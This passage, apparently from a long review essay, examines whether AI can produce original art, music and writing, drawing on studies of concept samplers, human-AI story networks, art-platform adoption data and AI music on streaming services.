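A combination that ranks first on both lists scores −178.5, because it is exactly what we would expect an artist to paint. One that ranks 10th for coherence and 250th for typicality scores 31.8. One that ranks last on both scores 0, so a nearly nonsensical combination scores higher than an obvious one. The main protection against nonsense is that every candidate comes from the coherence model.

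Simply making a model more random doesn't achieve the same thing. In one test, Artiles and colleagues started from "Romanticism" and "mountain" and made the coherence model's choices very random. None of the resulting combinations appeared in full in any painting in the collection. Yet for 62% of them, a single artist had used all the concepts across different paintings, so most of the combinations were still within an existing artist's repertoire.

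The sampler supplies ideas, GPT-4o turns them into a prompt, and an image generator draws the picture. A program drops concepts that have stopped producing anything different. One of the paper's example prompts describes women in kimonos reclining inside hollowed-out carrots that float in a dish of broth.

The researchers tested the sampler by replacing it with GPT-4o, random choice or 16 art students from Estonia and Germany, while keeping the rest of the process the same. Each method produced 160 pictures. Fifty people then compared pairs for originality and another fifty compared them for harmony. Each group made 5,000 comparisons.

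The students scored 0.055 for originality, the sampler 0.050 and GPT-4o 0.018. All three did significantly better than random choice, but they did not differ significantly from one another. If the scores use the standard scale for such comparisons, raters would prefer the sampler's picture to GPT-4o's only about 51% of the time. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the sampler outperformed GPT-4o on originality. The sampler was built to find strange ideas, but its advantage over GPT-4o was clearer for harmony, or how well the ideas looked together. It scored 0.147 for harmony and the students 0.094, which was not a significant difference, and both beat GPT-4o.

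Matching the art students is also a modest result, because the students chose words from a list and AI did the composing and drawing. In each round, the students also saw a suggestion from GPT-4o or the sampler, and they adopted about 15% of these suggestions.

The sampler and the students repeated themselves significantly less than GPT-4o did. On average, 59% of the concepts that GPT-4o chose in one run also appeared in its other runs, even though the runs began with different ideas. When GPT-4o could use any words, the figure was 74% on a slightly different measure, and the model kept returning to themes such as bioluminescence and cyberpunk.

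In longer runs of 200 rounds, the unrestricted GPT-4o came close to one of its earlier prompts 95% of the time, compared with 45% for the sampler. Random choice did so 48% of the time and got almost as far from its starting point as the sampler did. Exploring widely is therefore easy, and the sampler's contribution is keeping the pictures coherent while it explores.

The system is designed only to combine concepts from a fixed list. That list includes the painting styles, so the system could put a carrot into a ukiyo-e print but could not have invented ukiyo-e. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the collection mostly reflects a Western view of art history, so a combination that is rare in the collection might be common elsewhere.

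### How much a human idea adds

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a person gives an image generator an idea. They showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people. Participants looked at each shape for 45 seconds, listed what they imagined and drew one of their ideas.

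A specially trained version of Stable Diffusion XL then made drawings from the same shapes. In the self-guided condition, the prompt specified only a monochrome children's drawing. In the human-inspired condition, it also included a participant's idea, such as "whale" or "camping tent". Without knowing where the drawings came from, 255 people rated 1,000 of them on five qualities, including originality. The researchers combined the five ratings into a creativity score.

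| Source of drawings | Creativity score relative to artists |
|---|---|
| Visual artists | 0 |
| Other people | −0.42 |
| AI with a human idea | −0.51 |
| AI without one | −0.97 |

Adding the idea closed more than four-fifths of the AI's gap with the non-artists and nearly half of its gap with the artists. The remaining overall difference between the AI and the non-artists was not significant, but the non-artists still scored significantly higher on originality.

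Rondini and colleagues conclude that image generators are not yet autonomous creative agents. Their experiment supports this for the system they tested, but that system could only draw, whereas the human participants also thought of what to draw. A language model could have suggested a subject based on the shapes, such as a whale, but they didn't test whether its suggestions would have worked as well as the participants'. The image generator also dates from 2023, and asking it for a children's drawing may not have produced its best work.

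The creativity score is also broad, and may largely measure whether people liked a drawing. The five ratings were so closely correlated that one underlying factor explained more than 80% of the variation in people's judgments.

GPT-4o rated the same drawings and did not score the human ones significantly higher overall. It rated the AI drawings based on human ideas the most original. A system that used GPT-4o to select its most original drawings would therefore choose differently from a human audience.

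### What a model can make and what a user can get

A model may be able to produce unfamiliar work that no user ever manages to get from it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two problems. Suppose a user would give the ideal picture 10 points, the best picture the model can make 9 points, and the picture they actually get 5. The total shortfall is then

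(10 − 9) + (9 − 5) = 5

The first part is a limit on what the model can produce. The second part, four times as large here, comes from the user failing to steer the model to something it could have produced.

To measure steering alone, the researchers had ten image models make pictures and asked people to reproduce each one with the model that made it, so every target was within the model's range. Each person had five attempts, and 277 people worked on 554 targets. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

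Much of this improvement seems to have been luck. A language model rewrote each person's first prompt the same number of times without seeing the target or any of the pictures. The best result achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts. With 20 rewrites, the best result achieved 87%.

Steering worked better when people chose between pictures instead of describing what they wanted. In a second experiment with one older model, the program showed two variations of a picture in each round, and the user picked one or kept the current picture. With a version that had learned how much to vary the pictures, the average improvement was more than twice that from rewriting prompts. The advantage also held for abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

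New styles would be even harder to describe. Nobody in 1930 could have asked for bebop by name, although a listener might have picked it from a set of recordings. The audits of prompted music and writing may therefore underestimate what the models can produce. DarwinTunes and Picbreeder avoided this problem because their users chose among outputs and didn't have to describe what they wanted.

However, the experiment doesn't show that image models contain undiscovered styles, because its main targets came from ordinary image captions and so were pictures the models readily make. Artists also don't always have a fixed target, and when they don't, failing to steer the model can be useful. Similarly, the first guitarists to hear distortion were presumably trying to get a clean sound.

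### Painting styles learned from photographs

Another way to keep a system from imitating artists is to train it without any art. Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, trained a network only on photographs and gave it a simulated paintbrush. The network paints each photograph, and a second network is trained to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. The first network has too few strokes to copy every pixel, so it has to develop a way of painting that keeps enough information for the second network to recover the scene.

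Abrahamsen and Yao's work is a limited counterexample to the claim that a machine can get a painting style only by mixing styles from human paintings. They designed the brush, present the work as a proof of concept and report no ratings from viewers. They also don't compare the results with a historical record of painting, so painters may already have used the styles that are new to the system.

One of their corrections shows how designers can unintentionally remove unfamiliar results. They added a term that keeps the painting fairly close to the photograph, partly because the system otherwise swapped light and dark about half the time. The researchers treated the swap as a fault, although it was a workable convention because the second network could still recover the scene. A painter who made the same swap deliberately might have been given credit for the idea.

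*Opt-In Art* (2024) used a similar restriction for a different purpose. It trained an image generator on largely art-free data, then taught it individual styles from a few examples. The results suggest that ordinary pictures contain much of what a model needs to imitate a style. But the paper notes that photographers make aesthetic choices about composition and lighting, so a collection without paintings isn't free of artistic influence.

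### Originality where the result can be checked

The clearest evidence that AI can originate ideas comes from outside art. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does, so almost certainly no efficient method can do it.

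Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages her husband published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it a "crazy recursive construction". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a few spot checks expose errors. The proof used neither of the two familiar codes she named as alternatives. She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

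According to Aaronson, the same release included a method for multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones. It also contained an answer to a question about quantum computing that he had helped pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

These results refute the general claim that AI cannot have an original idea. The system learned from human mathematics and still went beyond it, so learning from past work does not by itself limit a machine to rearranging that work. People supplied the question, Subhash Khot's conjecture, and were making progress of their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread.

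The proof leaves the artistic claim open because it was valuable before anybody understood it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote that humans had so far apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. But a proof-checking program had confirmed this one, as winning had confirmed AlphaGo's strange moves, and no program could do the same for a symphony that seemed equally alien.

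A program can check the answers to some musical problems, such as writing a melody that fits against a delayed copy of itself, as in a canon, or one that still works when played backwards. A machine might well discover structures of this kind that no composer has found, but somebody would still have to decide whether they were worth hearing.

### Models that stop at a past date

Loukides's thought experiment partly avoids this difficulty, because later musicians and audiences have already taken up Beethoven's innovations. If a machine trained only on earlier music arrived at something similar, it would have found a style that people turned out to value.

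Researchers now have language models that could support a literary version of this test. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) lists several English models trained from scratch on old texts, with cut-offs between 1875 and 1946. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

So far, researchers have mostly tested such models' knowledge of the past. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether models could recall events after their cut-off and how surprising the events were to them. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent earlier periods, so it rewards fidelity to a period rather than departure from it.

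*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) came closer to testing invention. Its model, trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". This is a striking Victorian analogy, but the researchers supplied the modern idea it describes. None of these three studies tests whether a model trained only on texts up to 1913 would write anything like the modernist fiction of the 1920s.

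Judging such a test would also be hard. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's study, two humanities scholars each mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text. A judge who knows what James Joyce later wrote could search thousands of pages of output for a passage that happens to resemble his work.

The closest thing to a cut-off test in visual art is Lisi, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2019), *Modeling and Forecasting Art Movements with CGANs*. They used paintings from movements of the 15th to 20th centuries and tried to predict the movement that came next. One network turned each painting into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists within each movement. They then fitted the equation

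μₖ = α + kβ + Aμₖ₋₁ + ε

where μₖ is the average for movement number k, α is a constant, β is a steady trend, A describes how each movement depends on the one before, and ε is random error. Extending the equation by one step gave the average for a future movement, and an image generator produced paintings around that average. Lisi and colleagues compared these with Post-Minimalism, which they had left out of the training data, and with other recent art. They report that the average distance from their predictions was small.

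This is weaker evidence of invention than it may seem, because the equation continues trends across movements that art historians had already identified and ordered. A prediction can also match a movement's average without resembling its paintings. If half of a movement's paintings were nearly white and half nearly black, the average would be grey, and a generator that produced paintings around that average would make mostly grey ones.

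Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained only on music from before a cut-off date can produce later styles. Lisi and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had modelled the succession of musical genres in this way. One obstacle is the shortage of training data. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas the largest classical collection described earlier contains fewer than 10,000 pieces, many written after 1770.

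Keeping later material out is also difficult, as Liu found with Chinese texts. Liu's first program dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, so it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model was supposed to include nothing later than 1840, but it could continue a list of imperial reign names with the one that began in 1851. After Liu cleaned the collection, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Old scores could cause the same problem, since modern editors often add dynamics, phrasing and accompaniments that reflect later taste.

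## Studies of artists and AI systems working side by side

Most work made with AI still involves a person who types the request, edits the result or decides what to publish. Studies of such partnerships often find that AI helps individuals more than it increases variety across everyone's work. For example, a model's idea can make one person's story seem more original while making many people's stories more alike. In some experiments, though, people and AI together produced more varied work than either did alone. The results depend a lot on which part of the work the person does.

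### Two early results

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned writers to receive no AI ideas, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

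Raters scored the stories 5.4% higher for novelty when the writer could get one idea from an AI system, and 8.1% higher when the writer could get five. The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on a test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible, while the top scorers gained little.

In Doshi and Hauser's study, offering writers AI ideas also made their stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one idea and by 0.72 when they were offered five. Scores for the unassisted stories covered a range of only about 8 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. Someone who reads six stories is unlikely to notice the difference. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but the public gets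 a narrower range of stories.

The other early study, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), analysed over 4 million pictures by more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing website, including about 5,800 known to have adopted image generators. Compared with other users, the average adopter posted about 7 extra pictures in the month of adoption and 15 in the month after. By the sixth month, the rate at which viewers marked adopters' pictures as favourites had risen from 2% to 3%.

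Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of a picture's subject separately from that of its visual style. For subjects, average novelty fell after artists adopted AI, while the novelty of the most unusual pictures rose, though only with marginal significance. For style, both the average and the maximum fell. The finding that AI makes typical work more ordinary and the most unusual work more unusual therefore applies only to subject matter.

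Even the rise in maximum novelty could come simply from artists making more pictures. Suppose the novelty of an artist's pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most novel of ten pictures will be 1.54 above the mean on average, and the most novel of twenty will be 1.87 above it. If AI doubles the artist's output and lowers the mean by 0.2, the most novel picture will still be 0.13 more novel on average than before.

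### How everyone can become more original and more alike

Every story can become more novel while the collection becomes less diverse, because the new stories can differ more from earlier work and still be more similar to one another.

Suppose we can describe any story with two numbers, and the usual story is at (0, 0). Four writers each move away from it in a different direction. All four then get the same unusual idea from a model, at (8, 0), and each moves their story halfway towards it.

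| Writer | Story alone | Distance from the usual story | Story with AI | Distance from the usual story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 0) | 2 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Ben | (−2, 0) | 2 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Carla | (0, 2) | 2 | (4, 1) | 4.1 |
| Dev | (0, −2) | 2 | (4, −1) | 4.1 |

Every story is now more novel, and the average distance from the usual story has doubled. But the average distance between two writers' stories has halved, from 3.2 to 1.6. This would have happened wherever the AI's idea was, because moving every story halfway towards the same point halves the distances between them.

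*Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), describes a brainstorming study in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique without AI, but with ChatGPT 94% of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The loss of variety in this example comes from people arriving at the same idea rather than from using a machine. In another study the review cites, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, and only the group's ideas became more alike.

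If the problem is that people share the same ideas, giving them different ones should help. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026) reports a test in which researchers had a model write 300 plots in the voices of ten personas, then offered the plots to human writers. The resulting stories were about as diverse as stories by people working alone, and there was some evidence that they were more diverse when each writer received a single plot.

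### Who extends the frontier

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, asked whether new subjects in AI-assisted art come from a few "masterminds" or from a "hive mind" of many occasional contributors. They studied 31,076 people who posted digital art on one platform between August 2021 and December 2023, and matched users who adopted AI with similar users who didn't. They measured novelty as follows:

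1. A program describes the subject of each picture in words.
2. A text model turns the description into an embedding, which another program compresses from 384 numbers to five.
3. The researchers add points for 21,384 historical paintings and calculate the convex hull, which contains every possible blend of the points, as in Liang and Lu's model.
4. They count a picture at a corner of the hull as historically new.

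The two groups had similar frontiers before the image generator Midjourney came out in February 2022, and its release made no immediate difference. The adopters' frontier began to grow faster after Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in October 2022. Users could download that model, retrain it on niche material and add tools for controlling composition, which may be why it had a larger effect.

Among users who eventually adopted AI, a few "masterminds" dominated at first, and a broader "hive mind" contributed more later. Before AI, the top tenth of these users held nearly 35% of their group's corners. That share rose after Midjourney's release but had fallen to about 23% by the end of 2023, as more people contributed. Among non-adopters, the top tenth kept more than 30% throughout. "Mastermind" may be an overstatement, because the researchers ranked users by their corners over the whole period,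 which was bound to make those at the top look fairly consistent. The top fifth of adopters also posted 4.4 times as many pictures as the rest.

To find out how much volume mattered, Zhou and colleagues randomly discarded about 48% of the adopters' pictures after Midjourney's release, which brought their output down to the non-adopters' level. The adopters then had on average 2.1% fewer corners than the non-adopters, compared with 2.2% more at full output. Nearly doubling their output gave them only about 4% more corners. The researchers found no evidence that working with AI helped people find new subjects, except by letting them try more often.

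Artists who adopted AI produced many more works, but each work was slightly less likely to be novel. This is evidence against a strong form of creative partnership, and also against the idea that using AI must narrow what a community explores.

The measure covers only the subjects of pictures, so it leaves out much of what people value in art. A program shown one of Monet's haystacks would presumably describe it as a haystack in a field, which was not a new subject. The measure also misses new combinations that fall inside the hull, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art might be one. Conversely, a subject familiar from comics could count as historically new if it was missing from the historical paintings and the platform's earlier pictures. The measure also does not show whether anyone found the new subjects worth painting again.

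### Stories passed around a network

In most of these studies, researchers pooled works that people had made separately. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues argue that such a pool isn't a population, because its contributors don't build on one another's work. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) set up networks in which participants did build on one another's work.

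Each network was a grid of 25 places and ran for 25 rounds. In every round, the person or AI agent at each place picked a story from a neighbouring place, rewrote it and passed it on. All the networks began with the same short story about a man named John, who thinks he has lost his door key until he hears his cat playing with it inside. One network contained only people, one contained only GPT-4o agents, and the third was designed to be half people and half GPT-4o agents. Participants didn't know which stories came from AI.

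The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories, but its diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixed network began at about the same level as the human-only network, gained 0.098 and was the most diverse by the final rounds.

People and AI contributed different things. John, the cat and the keys from the original story remained at the end only in the human network. GPT-4o kept little of the original and often replaced it with dreams, dancing and the cosmos, so its stories moved away from the starting point but towards the same few themes. In the mixed network, people's vocabulary fell between that of the human network and that of GPT-4o. Shiiku and colleagues think the continuity people provided and the novelty AI introduced balanced each other.

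The mixed stories were more varied, but raters did not find them more creative. On a five-point scale, the AI-only stories averaged 3.57, the human stories 2.48 and the mixed stories 2.33, although the mixed stories improved over time. The diversity measure depends on shared words, so two stories that both mention John and his keys count as similar even if their plots have little in common. This may partly explain why the human network scored lowest on diversity.

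The mixed network could also be diverse without people and machines influencing each other. If people write about keys and machines write about stars, a collection containing both will be varied. The human network had 625 participants, exactly enough to fill 25 places for 25 rounds, so each kind of network seems to have run only once. A second run might have produced different results.

A larger version, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), partly answers these doubts. It studied 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents and found that mixed networks combined high creativity with the greatest diversity. People in mixed networks also wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people, a difference that pooling human and AI stories couldn't explain. Networks that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, gained part of the same benefit,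 so some of the advantage comes from mixing different kinds of contributor, even when none of them is human.

Outside such experiments, people usually know when they are working with a machine, and this can affect what they do. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues cite a study of musicians who believed they were improvising with an AI, even when a hidden person was responding. The musicians expected less musicality from their partner, felt less judged and took more creative risks.

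### Which job to leave to a person

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the human's job instead of the number of humans. They divided story writing into planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different contributor handling each step. In all, 333 people helped produce 427 stories.

Raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than stories from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less diverse. The researchers then had people do one of the jobs in an otherwise all-AI chain. Diversity increased much more when people planned or revised the stories than when they wrote or reviewed them. Human revision made the stories less creative, but human planning kept creativity at the level of the all-AI chains. The diversity added by human planning also lasted through all the later AI steps.

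Surprisingly, a person who writes the whole draft adds less variety than one who only plans it. Presumably an AI-written plan already determines most of what will happen in the story. The result agrees with Rondini and colleagues' finding that one human idea closed much of the gap between an image generator and human artists. But Li and colleagues' comparison between jobs is fairly uncertain, because each condition had only 20-odd chains.

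Li and colleagues' study conflicts with Shiiku's account of what each partner contributes. In Li's chains, people more often removed or transformed parts of a story, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what was there. In Shiiku's networks, people preserved material and the AI discarded it. The instructions may explain the difference, since Shiiku's participants had to elaborate creatively on a neighbour's story and Li's worked through separate stages of a draft. It therefore seems unwise to treat either role as fixed for humans or AI.

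For a culture without artists, the important question is whether a person has to do the planning. The persona experiment suggests that a model can supply varied plots, though people wrote the stories. Li and colleagues' result suggests that variety in a human plan can survive AI writing. None of these studies combined deliberately varied AI plans with AI writing and compared the results with human planning.

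### How pictures descend from one another

*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studies Artbreeder, a website where people make images with AI for fun. The site holds daily "remix parties", each of which starts from one seed image. Users can remix any image in the party by feeding it to an image generator, often with other images and a text prompt. An image can therefore have several parents, and each party produces a branching family tree. The study covers 130,882 images from 368 parties held between April 2024 and May 2025.

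They defined an image's novelty by how improbable it was under a statistical model of images and prompts from other parties. They then estimated how much a child image's novelty changes when each of the following increases by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same:

| Factor | Change in the child's novelty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the parent images | +0.457 |
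| Novelty of the text prompt | +0.253 |
| Distance between the parent images | +0.030 |
| Number of people in the party | +0.022 |
| Time since the party began | −0.010 |
| Number of parents | −0.130 |

Unusual parent images tend to produce unusual child images, but the children are less unusual than their parents. If we consider only this effect, a parent two standard deviations above average in novelty has a child about 0.9 above average and a grandchild about 0.4 above. An unusual picture therefore soon loses its influence unless somebody keeps adding unusual material. Using more parents lowers novelty, perhaps because the generator blends them, though parents that differ from one another raise it slightly.

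An image one standard deviation more novel received about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues call this paradoxical, but 1% is a very small effect, and their model explains only 9% of the variation in remixes. Complexity had a larger effect, with about 7% fewer remixes for each standard deviation increase in an image's number of distinct parts. The researchers compare this with sampling in hip-hop, where producers often choose drum breaks because they are simple and easy to alter. The parties' rules ask people to keep some aspect of the original, which may also discourage them from remixing the strangest images.

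This matters for the counterclaim that audiences can do the selecting. Cultural development depends more on which works people build on than on which works they like, so a system trained to maximize likes might produce pictures that people enjoy but nobody builds on.

The researchers also report that images drift towards common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, which they identified by looking at a map of the images. This resembles what happened in the all-AI image loops, though here people were choosing at every step. The direct effects in the researchers' model are weak. Novelty falls by only a hundredth of a standard deviation when time increases by one standard deviation, and an image's number of steps from the seed has no clear effect. However, these figures hold the parents' novelty constant, so they would not capture a decline passed from parent to child.

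### Who chooses to use AI

The art platform studies can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who adopts it. Zhou and Lee give the example of an artist who regains enthusiasm for making art. That artist might post more, explore new subjects and try an image generator all at once, and in a comparison with less enthusiastic artists, the whole change would look like an effect of AI. Matching artists on their earlier output doesn't solve this, because the enthusiasm returns at the same time as they start using AI.

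Both studies checked their results in several ways. Zhou and Lee tested whether bursts of interest could explain their results and concluded they could not. Zhou, Lee and Gu also compared adopters with a group of non-adopters, weighted so that their combined frontier matched the adopters' before Midjourney, and got similar results. They still describe their findings as suggesting a causal effect rather than proving one.

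Some artists use AI without saying so, so the comparison group includes some adopters. In Zhou, Lee and Gu's tests, having up to 30% hidden users in that group roughly halved the estimated effects but didn't reverse them. Non-adopters also see the AI pictures, which is a harder problem. They might borrow subjects from them, or avoid those subjects to stand out. Either response would change the comparison, and the researchers have no second platform without AI to compare with.

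Doshi and Hauser assigned access to AI at random, so their result doesn't depend on who chose to adopt it. But they studied amateurs writing eight sentences, and the platform studies cover hobbyists more than professionals. According to Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, professional artists get more out of the same systems than other people do, so these results may not hold for professionals.

### Whether a new style lasts

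Short experiments have the opposite weakness, because they can show what caused a difference but not whether it will matter in ten years. Shiiku's participants each rewrote only one story, so no one had time to develop a style, gather followers or get bored. An increase in diversity over 25 rounds might continue, level off or reverse.

In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) predicts that AI will first make work more uniform, and that this uniformity will later help people combine ideas from different fields, provided they actively curate what AI gives them. For example, a writer could put science-fiction characters into the standard structure of a Western. Ghafouri offers historical parallels, such as the printing press, but no new data. A study lasting a few weeks couldn't show whether the initial loss of variety was temporary or permanent.

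The longer record of Go games complicates the encouraging story of AlphaGo. After AlphaGo, professionals at first departed from known opening sequences earlier and more often. But a study that Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues cite compared this change with four centuries of recorded games and found only a modest, short-lived disruption of openings. The diversity of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Someone who looked only at games since 2016 could blame AI for a decline that began decades earlier.

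## AI music on the market, and who pays for original work

Estimates of the share of new releases in 2026 that are fully AI-generated range from about a quarter to a half, but these tracks account for at most a few percent of listening. The listening figure matters more here, because a new style can change a culture only if people hear it and build on it. Original musicians also need to make a living, and one economic model predicts that a market for training data would discourage them more than it would discourage imitators. However, the model's assumptions fit question-answering chatbots better than they fit music.

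### Many uploads, few listeners

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In January 2025 it received about 10,000 a day (*AI Music Just Hit 44% of All Uploads in 2026*, 2026). But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer.

Many of those streams come from fraudsters who upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. A second-hand report of Apple Music's figures puts AI tracks at more than a third of uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. The upload figures mainly reflect how cheap it has become to make a track.

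Deezer keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most users are unlikely to come across them, and it is too early to conclude that listeners have heard AI music and rejected it. New tracks also compete with decades of older music. If everything released this year got 10% of all streams, AI tracks with 1% of all streams would have a tenth of the audience for new music, which is far below their share of uploads but not negligible. A few AI acts have found an audience, such as The Velvet Sundown, whose songs have reached millions of streams.

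Deezer also checked the music libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026. Nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track, whereas 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The 57% figure is compatible with AI music being a very small share of the tracks in these libraries. If one track in 500 were generated and these tracks were spread at random, about 57% of libraries with 420 tracks would contain at least one.

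### Where the 40% figure came from

In August 2026, several music sites reported that nearly 40% of new music involved AI. The headline *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) overstated the finding, because the data included tracks that people had made partly with AI. *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* (Simpson) described it more accurately. Both reports used figures from SubmitHub, a company that musicians pay to send their songs to playlist curators and blogs.

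SubmitHub ran its detector on more than a million tracks released in July. *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 23.2% were fully generated and 15.3% were hybrids, in which people had edited or processed AI audio, for a total of 38.5%. None of the three articles explains how SubmitHub chose the tracks, so it is unclear how well they represent all new music. The detector examines only sound, so a song with AI lyrics and a human band would count as human.

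| Source | What it counted | Fully generated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, October 2026 | New tracks | Over 50% on peak days | Not counted |
| SubmitHub, July 2026 | New tracks | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Deezer, October 2026 | Streams | 1–3% | Not counted |

SubmitHub's *AI Song Checker* describes a detector that combines two models. One turns the recording into a picture of its frequencies and looks for textures typical of AI generators. The other follows melody, harmony and rhythm over time. Deezer's tool looks for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* describes a browser tool that finds artifacts too subtle for people to hear. All these detectors need updating as generators change, and heavy editing can fool SubmitHub's.

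Among artists whose tracks SubmitHub flagged, 31% said they had used no AI. Simpson points out that the detector may be wrong, the artists may be hiding something, or both. SubmitHub's claimed accuracy of 99.4% favours the explanation that artists are hiding something. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.6% of human tracks, those would make up only about 1% of everything it flagged. If all the denials were true, and the artists who made them were typical of flagged artists, the tool would be wrongly flagging about 16% of human tracks. But tracks in a benchmark may be easier to classify than real releases, and some artists may not have known that a sample they bought was generated.

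The hybrid tracks may be the most interesting ones for the future of music. They would include work by a producer who cuts up generated audio the way hip-hop producers cut up old records. In September, SubmitHub announced that it would block tracks it judged 85% likely to be AI from its main promotion services, giving up 10% of its revenue, according to Hypebot's *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue to Keep AI Music* (2026). SubmitHub's score doesn't distinguish fully generated audio from heavily processed AI audio, so the block can also exclude musicians who are trying to turn generated sound into something else.

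Other schemes do distinguish between fully generated and AI-assisted music. In July 2026, record industry bodies introduced optional "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels for tracks, according to ARIA (2026), the Australian recording industry association. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports that Deezer plans a filter to remove only fully generated tracks from search results. Its chief executive says this is because AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect.

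### What people ask song generators for

People who use song generators mostly seem to ask for familiar kinds of music. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) collected data on 101,953 songs that users made with Suno and Udio between May and October 2024. They removed duplicate, very long and non-English requests, and a program sorted the remaining 16,881 into 81 groups by meaning.

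Most groups formed around a genre or an instrument, and others around subjects such as pets, coffee, summer and stand-up comedy. Some requests apparently came from an automated service that filled in a template with a mood, a name and a genre, though it occasionally left the genre unfilled.

Suno and Udio encourage users to describe music with tags. When Casini and colleagues collected songs from the two services, both suggested tags to click. Suno told users that its models understood "genres and vibes" but not artists' names, and Udio replaced artists' names with generic tags. A user who wanted a style that had no name would have had to describe it some other way.

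The study probably misses many of the more ambitious users. Only about a quarter of the Suno songs came with a request of this kind, because users could instead write their own lyrics and describe the musical style separately. Those who did presumably cared more about the result. A request for jazz can also produce strange jazz, so we can't tell from the requests how original the songs were.

None of these sources documents a style that began with generated music and then spread to other musicians. This is weak evidence that no such style exists, because none of them was designed to find one. Casini and colleagues classified what users typed, while Deezer and SubmitHub counted tracks. Identifying such a style would require dated examples of its first generated tracks and evidence that musicians later copied them. It might well start in a small online scene, as rap started in the South Bronx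 years before it reached the charts.

### What listeners can hear and what they like

People often can't tell whether a song is AI-generated. In *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), 308 listeners heard pairs of songs, one made with Suno and the other by an independent musician. The researchers took the generated songs from a Reddit forum where users share their work, rather than making them for the test. When listeners picked one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike.

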